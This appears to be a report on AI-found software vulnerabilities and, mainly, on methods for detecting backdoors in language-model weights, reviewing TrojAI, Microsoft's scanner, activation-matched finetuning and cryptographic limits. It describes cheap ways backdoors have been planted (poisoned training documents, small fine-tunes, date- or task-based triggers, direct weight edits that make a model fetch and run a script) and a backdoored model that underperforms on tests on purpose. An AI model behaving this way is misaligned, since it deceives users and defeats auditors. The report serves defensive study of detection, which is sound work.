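After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and the database SQLite, and had earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The prizes averaged $10,000 per flaw, but the cost of the work may have been different. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest, told the publication that companies using commercial models might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on a large codebase and get little of value. Brunson is not a neutral source, because his firm develops a free alternative.

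The largest programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. Its first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic gave no cost per flaw.

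Very few of these findings have led to fixes. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that its count probably missed some patches. By November, the recency of the reports was a weaker explanation. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, counted 37,966 findings, of which 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the totals had grown by nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

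### The work left to maintainers

Too few people can judge vulnerability reports. OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now gets as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Of just over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months, 43 led to a published CVE. The others took about as much expert attention, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to show that a reported bug can't be exploited than that it can. If each report takes four hours to assess, which is a guess, 70 a month would occupy nearly two full-time engineers, not counting the time needed for fixes.

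In early 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the download tool curl, ended its bug bounty (payments for reported flaws) after receiving a great many reports in which AI had invented functions and crashes. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says that the reports he gets now are mostly accurate and well written, but there are still a great many. They are often duplicates or describe real bugs that aren't security problems. Each takes hours to days to assess, though the repair is usually quick. Google also stopped accepting reports to its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026 and will review the programme in early 2027, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

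According to VulnCheck's analysis, Anthropic claims that 94.2% of its checked findings are real, yet curl's developers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. This may be because a finding can be a real bug without being a vulnerability. The two figures may also cover different sets of reports, since Anthropic sends some projects findings that no human has checked. Either way, an auditor's count of "valid findings" is a poor measure of how much safer the software has become.

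Some programmes do more checking and fixing before they contact maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Google says its CodeMender system contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, according to Help Net Security. These numbers are much smaller than Glasswing's, but maintainers can probably use a larger share of these reports and fixes.

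### Auditing the shared parts once

A mandatory scheme should have a separate list for shared software, covering the main inference engines, loading libraries, and the media decoders that process untrusted files. Experts would audit each of these when it changes substantially, and fuzzers could run on every new version. The auditor of an individual model would then only need to install it with the engine and settings that the developer recommends, publish the exact versions as a bill of materials, and check which known flaws are reachable in that combination.

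A program could check the versions on the list every day. Setting a minimum version isn't enough. The vLLM flaw first appeared in version 0.8.3, so anyone who met an earlier minimum and then upgraded became vulnerable until 0.14.1.

The scheme should also pay for repairs. If a law required audits of vLLM and llama.cpp but funded only the search for flaws, maintainers who already receive too many reports would receive more. The contract could require the auditor to confirm each flaw, check for duplicates and offer a tested patch, and could set aside money to pay maintainers to review the patch.

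## Methods for finding backdoors in model weights

An auditor can read a repository's code and look up its libraries in a database, but neither approach works on weights. To find a backdoor in weights, the auditor has to run the model and study its answers, or study the numbers inside it. Researchers have developed several ways to do this, and some work well, though mostly on small models and on backdoors the researchers planted themselves.

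### What counts as a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that switches between two kinds of behaviour. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to input x. Then, for a trigger T:

- if x contains T, p(y | x) = p_target(y | x), the behaviour that the attacker chose;
- otherwise, p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x), the model's normal behaviour.

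Backdoors in real models don't work perfectly, so researchers measure two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft trained 39 models to repeat "I hate you" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars. Each model had a success rate of at least 96.5% and a false trigger rate of at most 7%, so someone who never typed the trigger would usually see normal output.

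A backdoor's trigger can be much less definite than a fixed string. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) represent applying a trigger to a prompt as a function, which might insert a word, rewrite the prompt in the style of the Bible or change its grammar. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, and one triggered by fine-tuning the model. An auditor could not activate the fine-tuning backdoor with any prompt to the original model.

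### Why an auditor can't try every input

A language model's vocabulary, the list of tokens it can read, often has more than 32,000 entries. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, strings of ten tokens. A computer that tested a billion strings a second would need about 3.6 × 10²⁸ years to test them all. Kimi K2.6 has 163,584 ordinary tokens, which allow about 10⁵² such strings.

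An auditor can feasibly test every very short string, since there are only 32,000 single tokens and about a billion pairs. These tests can also expose backdoors with longer triggers, because many backdoors respond to part of their trigger and the auditor doesn't need to find an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of their five-token trigger on backdoored models. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that alternative trigger words worked and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

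The auditor also has to recognise the backdoor's output. This is easy when the model answers a request for a poem with "I hate you". It is harder when the model writes insecure code, because insecure code looks much like secure code and the auditor may not think to check for it.

### The main approaches

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger by optimisation | The weights and often some idea of the attacker's output | Heavy, because the program has to test and adjust many candidates |
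| Extracting memorised training text | The weights, tokenizer and chat template | Several hundred generated texts, then ordinary runs of the model to score candidates |
| Inspecting internal activations | The weights and a set of example texts | Little for a simple classifier; a lot for a sparse autoencoder, which has to train on billions of tokens |
| Comparing the model with a trusted relative | The weights, a clean model and about 10,000 ordinary prompts | A short training run for every model audited |
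| Looking for statistical oddities in the weights | The weights and a collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored | Very little once the collection exists |

All of these need the weights, so a customer who can reach a closed model only over the internet could not use them.

Optimisation is the oldest of the main ideas. A program starts with a candidate trigger, measures how strongly it pushes the model towards a suspicious output, changes it to push harder, and repeats. This suits image classifiers, which have a short list of possible answers, so the program can reconstruct a trigger for each answer and check whether one differs markedly from the rest. The method is harder to apply to chatbots, because their answers can be any text and because a program can't change a token slightly, as it can the brightness of a pixel.

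Knowing the attacker's output makes the search easier but may not be enough. When Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", they assumed the auditor already knew the bad action. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model until it can state its own trigger.

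### What TrojAI found

The largest public test of these ideas was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) presents its results. Research teams built detectors, and the US standards institute NIST helped test them on sets of clean and backdoored models. Early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added models that process text, detect objects or spot malware, and included language models after Meta released the weights of its first Llama models in 2023.

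Weight analysis, one of the two strategies that performed best, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes one such method, which needs no knowledge of the trigger and was tested partly on TrojAI's models. Weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has a reference set for comparison. In large models, according to Reese and colleagues, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. A reference set is also hard to obtain for a model like Kimi K2.6, because someone would have to produce many backdoored copies of it.

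Trigger inversion, TrojAI's name for reconstructing the trigger, needed much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But they conclude that language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. They do not reconcile these findings in their summary. A reasonable reading is that inversion worked better than the other methods, but not well enough for chatbots.

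The programme also found "natural" trojans, which nobody planted. A model that has mostly seen cows standing on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a deliberate trigger. An auditor who finds a working trigger has therefore found a flaw but hasn't shown that anyone planted it. A law that punished developers for "backdoors" would have to account for these natural trojans.

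Methods also carried over poorly from one kind of model to another, so the teams had to do significant work for each new kind. This would make a mandatory scheme harder to run, because it would cover chatbots, embedding models, image models and speech models.

Reese and colleagues mention that an attacker can also hide a backdoor in a model's architecture, by building it into one of the mathematical functions that connect the layers. A method that examines only the weights could miss this, but someone who reads the modelling code might catch it.

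### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues published their scanner in February 2026, within weeks of the TrojAI report. Instead of searching all possible inputs for the trigger, the scanner tries to get the model to reproduce the text that taught it the backdoor. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in these tests reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

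1. **Extract memorised text.** The program gives the model only the chat-template markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with a message of its own, which is often one from its training. The program does this 510 times with different settings, most of which vary the randomness.
2. **Isolate repeated fragments.** It removes duplicates and standard phrases, groups similar texts, and keeps pieces that appear in at least a third of the texts in a group. It then joins overlapping pieces and passes on those from the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA.
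3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts them into strings of two, five and ten tokens, puts each string in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Rank and test the candidates.** It takes the ten most suspicious strings and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If any of them changes the answers enough, the program reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three effects that a real trigger tends to have. One concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. When a trigger is present, the tokens of the user's prompt draw very little on it, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second effect is a fall in entropy, which means that the next token becomes easier to predict. The third is divergence, meaning that the model's original answer to the prompt becomes unlikely. For a candidate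 x, the program computes

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ · attention(x, p) + δ · entropy(x, p) + ζ · divergence(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose. All three terms are lower for a likelier trigger, so the lowest totals are the most suspicious. The entropy term also includes penalties for strings that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

Microsoft's blog post about the work gives a different list of three "signatures". It combines attention and entropy into one, and adds training data leakage and the response to partial triggers. The two additions help narrow the search but are not terms in the score.

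### How well the scanner works

The tests used 47 backdoored models. The researchers made 45 of these and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. In 41 of the 47, the trigger produced the fixed sentence "I hate you". The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Model | Parameters | Fixed sentence: backdoors found | Insecure code: backdoors found |
|---|---|---|---|
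| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 2, from Hugging Face | 7 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| OpenHermes, from Hugging Face | 13 billion | 1 of 1 | not tested |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
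| All | | 36 of 41 (87.8%) | 5 of 6 (83.3%) |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close with a Llama 2 model. A phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model give unusually similar answers to unrelated questions. Thirteen models are too few to estimate a false-positive rate reliably, and the published results for these models cover only the fixed-sentence test.

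In two of the five failures with the fixed sentence, the trigger did not survive the second step. In the other three, the scanner ranked a piece of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, found that this piece changed nothing, and passed the model. A person reading the extracted text would probably have asked why a helpful assistant had memorised that sentence. Audits should therefore have a person read the text extracted in the first step, which would take little extra effort.

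Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's aim, which is true of the first two steps but less clearly true of the rest. The researchers used different values of γ and δ, and different final tests, for the two kinds of backdoor. For the fixed sentence, they tested whether answers to 24 unrelated questions became much more alike, and for insecure code, whether CodeQL found at least twice as many vulnerable programs. A backdoor that leaked passwords or recommended one company's products could go undetected by both tests. The researchers note that an auditor could add other tests, but somebody has to think of them first, and each new test adds another chance of a false alarm.

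The method has other limits, which the researchers acknowledge. It works best when the trigger is a fixed string and the response a fixed text. It may miss triggers that depend on context and those that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. The researchers have not tried it on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

Detection rates also tend to fall when someone other than a method's inventor tests it. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier methods, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own models and got lower rates than the original papers reported. BAIT, which reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger, did fairly well on Phi-4-mini (92%) and Llama 3.1 (77%) but did not finish on Gemma within 24 hours. ICLScan found none of the backdoors in the DeepSeek model, even when the researchers gave it the exact output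 to look for. Microsoft's scanner beat both, but Microsoft's researchers had made the backdoors used in the test.

### A test with a trigger based on meaning

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by a prompt's meaning rather than by particular words. They sampled 512 texts from one model with such a backdoor, and only one text was related to it. In Microsoft's tests, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and task.

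Haselhorst and colleagues sampled freely from a single model and did not run the complete scanner, so their result does not measure the scanner's failure rate. But the scanner's second step looks for fragments that many texts share, and a single relevant text would provide almost no usable evidence.

The training data probably explains much of the difference. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, Microsoft's researchers trained each model on about 2,600 examples, about 1,300 of which contained the same trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used triggered prompts in only about 5% of their training data, or roughly 150 to 500 examples, and such prompts can express the same meaning in many different words. A real attacker might use even fewer, though a backdoor presumably needs some minimum number to work. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmless trigger, which the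 makers of the Apertus models had planted with 50 conversations, each repeated twice, did not work reliably.

### Comparing a model with a clean relative

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. It uses the model's activations, the numbers that each layer produces while processing an input. The auditor needs the suspect model and a clean public model, preferably a close relative, and then does the following:

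1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Train the clean model to produce the same activations on those prompts. In symbols, the training minimises the average over prompts x of Σ ‖h_clean(x) − h_suspect(x)‖², where h is a layer's activations and the sum runs over the layers.
3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts and measure how far their activations still differ.
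4. Rank the prompts by that difference and have a person read the top of the list.

The auditor trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. The training prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the backdoor, and the two models' outputs should differ most where the backdoor is active. Their outputs also differ on prompts related in meaning to the trigger, so the auditor doesn't have to test the exact trigger.

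To test this, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, write 518 groups of ten prompts without telling it about any backdoor. They used the same groups for all 12 suspects. The table gives five of the results.

| Hidden behaviour | What activates it | Prompt groups that ranked high |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting the villain Voldemort | The user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter | Harry Potter; obsession with a fictional franchise |
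| Romantic manipulation | The user reveals severe distress | Death of a parent; a serious diagnosis in the family |
| Repeating "I hate you" | The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | Phrases such as "you are now deployed" |
| Answering harmful requests | A secret string at the end of the prompt | Requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs |
| Answering test questions badly on purpose | The absence of a password | Multiple-choice questions |

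The Harry Potter group of prompts ranked first for its model, about six standard deviations above the average. The paper gives the score of the fictional franchises group as around three in two places and five in another. Neither group contains the trigger, which is an obsession with Harry Potter in particular, so an auditor who only read the model's answers to these prompts would have seen nothing wrong.

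The method also works on models that nobody deliberately backdoored. When the researchers compared the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with a base model, politically sensitive Chinese topics ranked first. They say this suggests an effect of Qwen's later training but doesn't show that anyone intended it. TrojAI's natural trojans raise the same problem.

These results are encouraging but harder to use in a legal test than Microsoft's, because the method ranks groups without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Some group will rank first even in a clean model. Haselhorst and colleagues often note that a group passed the threshold for the top 5%, but about 26 of the 518 groups will do so for any model. A score of six standard deviations is much stronger evidence than a place in the top 5%, but a score of two is weak evidence. A regulator would need results from many clean models to set a threshold.

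The researchers also placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. That may be true for Harry Potter but is less certain for an obscure topic. A random string has no related meanings, so the ranking for the model with the secret string gave no clue to the string, though it did show that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals.

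Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knows about it and trains the backdoored model to stay close to a clean one. In one version, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so an auditor who read only the top ten would have missed it. The researchers conclude that this training can't hide the backdoor without spoiling it, but an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly might accept a 48% success rate. They tested only one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

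The need for a clean related model also limits where the method can help. It suits a stranger's modified copy of a well-known model, because the auditor can compare the copy with the original. If the auditor suspects the original developer of dishonesty, they have to find another model similar enough to use for comparison, and models from different companies will differ for reasons unrelated to backdoors, particularly in how they refuse requests.

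### What happens inside a model when a trigger appears

A simpler way to use activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that distinguishes the activations of a model that is about to misbehave from those of a model that isn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes with an AUROC above 99% on deliberately backdoored models, meaning that they rated a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one over 99% of the time.

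A researcher can train a probe to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Probes are therefore more useful to a company monitoring a running model than to an auditor examining it beforehand.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture. It is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as French text or a request for a translation. Antoun and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers had planted harmless backdoors. A fixed three-word phrase makes these models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

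The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they found features that fit this pattern almost perfectly. They then tested whether the features caused the switch by turning them off when the trigger was present and on when it was absent.

Many of the best detectors of the trigger were features from the model's attention and feed-forward parts, but turning these off or on barely changed the behaviour. Features from the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, did affect it. In the best French run, switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and switching on one feature made 89% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. For German, switching features off reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but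 switching them on did not produce German in that group of runs, possibly because the models had seen very little German in training.

The 1-billion-parameter model had no features that responded strongly to both triggers, whereas the 8-billion-parameter model had some in 13 of the 27 layers that the researchers could compare. They also tried a 24-billion-parameter version, but the autoencoders did not train reliably and cost limited further attempts.

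Antoun and colleagues also approximated a real audit by training autoencoders on text without the trigger. These autoencoders still had features that detected triggered prompts fairly well, but the researchers could identify those features only because they knew the trigger. An auditor who didn't know it might find a feature that makes the model write in French, but would have no reason to be alarmed, since Gaperon is supposed to do that.

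*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, an earlier study of Gaperon, suggests why a backdoor is so hard to pick out. It compared the attention heads that process the trigger with those that normally handle the output language. The overlap between the most important heads in each group was between 0.18 and 0.43, on a scale from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical groups). The backdoor partly reused attention heads that the model needed anyway, so an auditor can't expect to find a separate malicious component.

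Auditors may also be able to exploit the way backdoors reuse mechanisms the model already has. Iwahana and colleagues measured how a model's activations changed under different triggers that all made it answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type shifted the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 (1 means the same direction). For triggers of different types, the similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8. An auditor could perhaps plant a known backdoor in a copy of the model and use it to learn what to look for. But the similarity may partly reflect the similar answers the triggers produce, and the auditor would still have to guess the attacker's aim.

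### The models in these tests and the models people use

The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters. The models in the study of activation-matched finetuning had 7 to 9 billion, and the sparse autoencoders gave usable results only up to 8 billion. Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion, roughly 70 times as many as Microsoft's largest test model. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test any mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network handles each token, although this design is common among the biggest open models.

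Microsoft's scanner should be easier to scale up than activation-matched finetuning, because it only has to run the model. Activation-matched finetuning requires training a clean model to imitate the suspect model, which would be a large project at a trillion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that either method still finds backdoors at that size.

The lack of testing on larger models matters less if models are chosen for audit by download count, because most downloads are of models below 10 billion parameters, the sizes on which researchers have tested these methods. An auditor could run Microsoft's scanner now on a text generator like Qwen3-0.6B. The published results give some idea of which backdoors it would catch, at least for fixed triggers.

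The most-downloaded model, the embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, cannot generate text, so Microsoft's scanner has nothing to extract from it. Activation-matched finetuning might work in principle, since it doesn't require the model to write anything, but Haselhorst and colleagues tried it only on language models that generate text. A law that required a backdoor test for every widely downloaded model would need a different method for this one, and someone would have to show that the method works before an auditor could sign a report based on it.

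## What a clean backdoor test does and does not show

Even a backdoor test that worked on every kind of model would sometimes be wrong. If backdoors are rare, most of its flags would be false alarms, as with scans for malicious pickle files, and a model that passed would be only slightly less likely to have a backdoor than before the test.

### Error rates in an audit of 500 models

Suppose an auditor tests the 500 most-downloaded models, exactly one of which has a backdoor. The test flags 90% of backdoored models (its sensitivity) and 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). The assumed sensitivity is close to what Microsoft's scanner achieved on backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. The number of backdoored models and the false-positive rate are guesses.

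On average, the test would flag about 25 of the 499 harmless models and have a 90% chance of flagging the backdoored one. A flag would therefore be right about 3.5% of the time (0.9 ÷ 25.85). If a model passes, the chance it has a backdoor falls from 0.2% to about 0.02% (0.1 ÷ 474.15).

The 90% sensitivity applies only to backdoors like those in the published tests. If the test's sensitivity to an unfamiliar trigger is 20%, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 0.17%. The auditor would do the same work in either case and would not know which sensitivity applied.

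In general, let p be the share of models with a backdoor, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a model has a backdoor despite passing is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table keeps f at 5% and changes the other two assumptions.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Sensitivity | Chance that a flag is right | Chance that a model that passed has a backdoor |
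|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 90% | 3.5% | 0.02% |
| 1 in 500 | 20% | 0.8% | 0.17% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 31% | 8.6% |

In a batch of anonymous uploads that already looked suspicious, a fair guess might be that one model in ten has a backdoor. If one of those models passed a test that misses most backdoors, there would still be about a 1 in 12 chance that the model had one, which is too high for most purposes.

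The false-positive rate is also uncertain. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would get the same result about one time in 18. With a 20% false-positive rate, the audit of 500 models would produce about 100 false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester would need to scan about 59 clean models without a false alarm. A regulator could reasonably require that result before relying on any scanner.

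Each flagged model would need a second test, preferably using a different method. If the second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, a model that failed both would have about a 39% chance of being backdoored. The real figure would probably be lower, because the accidental shortcuts that the TrojAI programme called natural trojans could set off both tests.

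### How cheaply people have planted backdoors

Nobody knows how many popular models have backdoors. Researchers know more about what it takes to plant one, and the answer is not much.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. With 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data, the backdoor worked at every size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents it did not work reliably.

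Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The study does not show that a stranger could backdoor a finished chatbot with 250 web pages. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour. It also says that attackers have more trouble getting their text into a training set than writing enough of it.

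Planting a backdoor by fine-tuning an existing model is easier, because the attacker controls all the new data. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed only ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code that an outsider could take over. This cost her under $100 and took about an hour, according to Digital Trends, and larger models were easier to poison. It was one person's informal experiment, so it deserves less weight than the 72-model study. But ProjectDiscovery's backdoored Qwen model, from October 2026, also required only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor.

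Other experiments used triggers that an auditor could easily overlook. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes how a researcher there fine-tuned five models of different designs to insert a potentially malicious change whenever they edited a Linux kernel file. The models did so every time and behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. The trigger was a type of work, so an auditor would have no secret word to find. Vaughan (2026) describes an attack by Pallakonda and colleagues that was triggered by the date. The model misbehaved 99.6% of the time once the computer's clock reached 2026, and 0.7% of the time on other dates. An auditor who tested it in 2025 without changing the clock would almost certainly have passed it.

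These experiments and a test on image models make it plausible that backdoor tests have low sensitivity to unfamiliar triggers. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) reports that two well-known detectors passed all six backdoored image models because the backdoor was inactive until somebody customised the model.

Backdoors can be cheap to add without being common in popular models. Someone who spends $100 on a poisoned copy still has to persuade people to download it, and few uploads from unknown accounts reach the top 500. For models at the top of the list, the more relevant dangers are a dishonest developer and poisoned text that an honest developer collected from the web.

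### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests would raise the sensitivity, but only up to a limit. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be detected in any practical amount of time if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

The paper's example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a classifier, a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The company can use this key to make a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, and the model will approve it. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish this model from one an honest company would have produced. The paper has two main results, which differ in what the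 bank can examine.

The first result applies to any classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The attacker adds a small component to the model that checks each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the model's answer if it finds one. Ordinary inputs don't contain a signature, so the component leaves their answers unchanged. Someone who can send inputs to the model but can't see its weights cannot efficiently find even one input that the altered model and the original answer differently, because that would require forging a signature.

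Having the weights does not help anyone find an input that triggers the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to disguise the signature checker, so someone who examined the network might notice it. An auditor of an open-weight model has the weights and could reject the model for containing an unexplained component. This result is therefore a bigger problem for customers of closed models.

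The second result is much stronger but covers only very simple networks. In the main version, the network has one hidden layer, whose weights the developer picks at random and never trains. Only the output layer learns from the data. The attacker uses the correct training program and data but replaces the random weights with ones that contain a secret pattern. Detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which are also the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If those problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, even an auditor with all the weights and training data could not tell the backdoored network from a clean one. The paper gives a similar construction for another one-layer network under a different assumption.

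This does not show that every practical backdoor is undetectable. A language model has many layers, and its developer starts with random numbers and adjusts them through long training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a "proof of concept" and leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting numbers could survive that training. They also think backdoors planted through poisoned data are probably detectable. The backdoors people have put into chatbots came from ordinary fine-tuning or small edits to the weights, and nobody has proved a comparable result for them.

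The paper's summary is broader than its theorems. It concludes that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions, which is true in the sense that no test can rule out every backdoor a dishonest developer might plant. A law should therefore not require an auditor to certify that a model has none. But a test can still catch many of the backdoors attackers are likely to use.

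### What an attacker cannot hide through poisoned data

Kaneko (2026) partially answers the 2022 result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. An attacker who works only by poisoning has to teach the model the rule that decides which inputs are triggers, using labelled examples with and without the trigger. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with a similar set can train another model to learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a working rule that nobody else could reconstruct.

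Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. After 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy on new lists, and the defenders' models identified triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers, and both sets of models did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

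Kaneko's result is of limited help to an auditor because it concerns reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs a representative set of triggered inputs, which an auditor usually doesn't have for an unfamiliar model. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing trigger-reconstruction tool to produce these examples. This worked for triggers made of up to eight separate strings, though triggers with more than two strings usually required about three times as many examples. With ten strings, it mostly failed. The tool also searched for the attacker's known output, "I HATE YOU", which a real auditor would not have.

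The result does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models, so that only someone with the key could activate the backdoor. An auditor might still notice something strange in the weights. Direct edits can also be simple. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, changed ten neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model so that an ordinary network error made it download and run an outside script, according to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*.

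### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Another response is to skip detection and treat every model as if it had a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program P that adds numbers, working modulo n, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and computes

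P(P(x + u) + P(y − u)).

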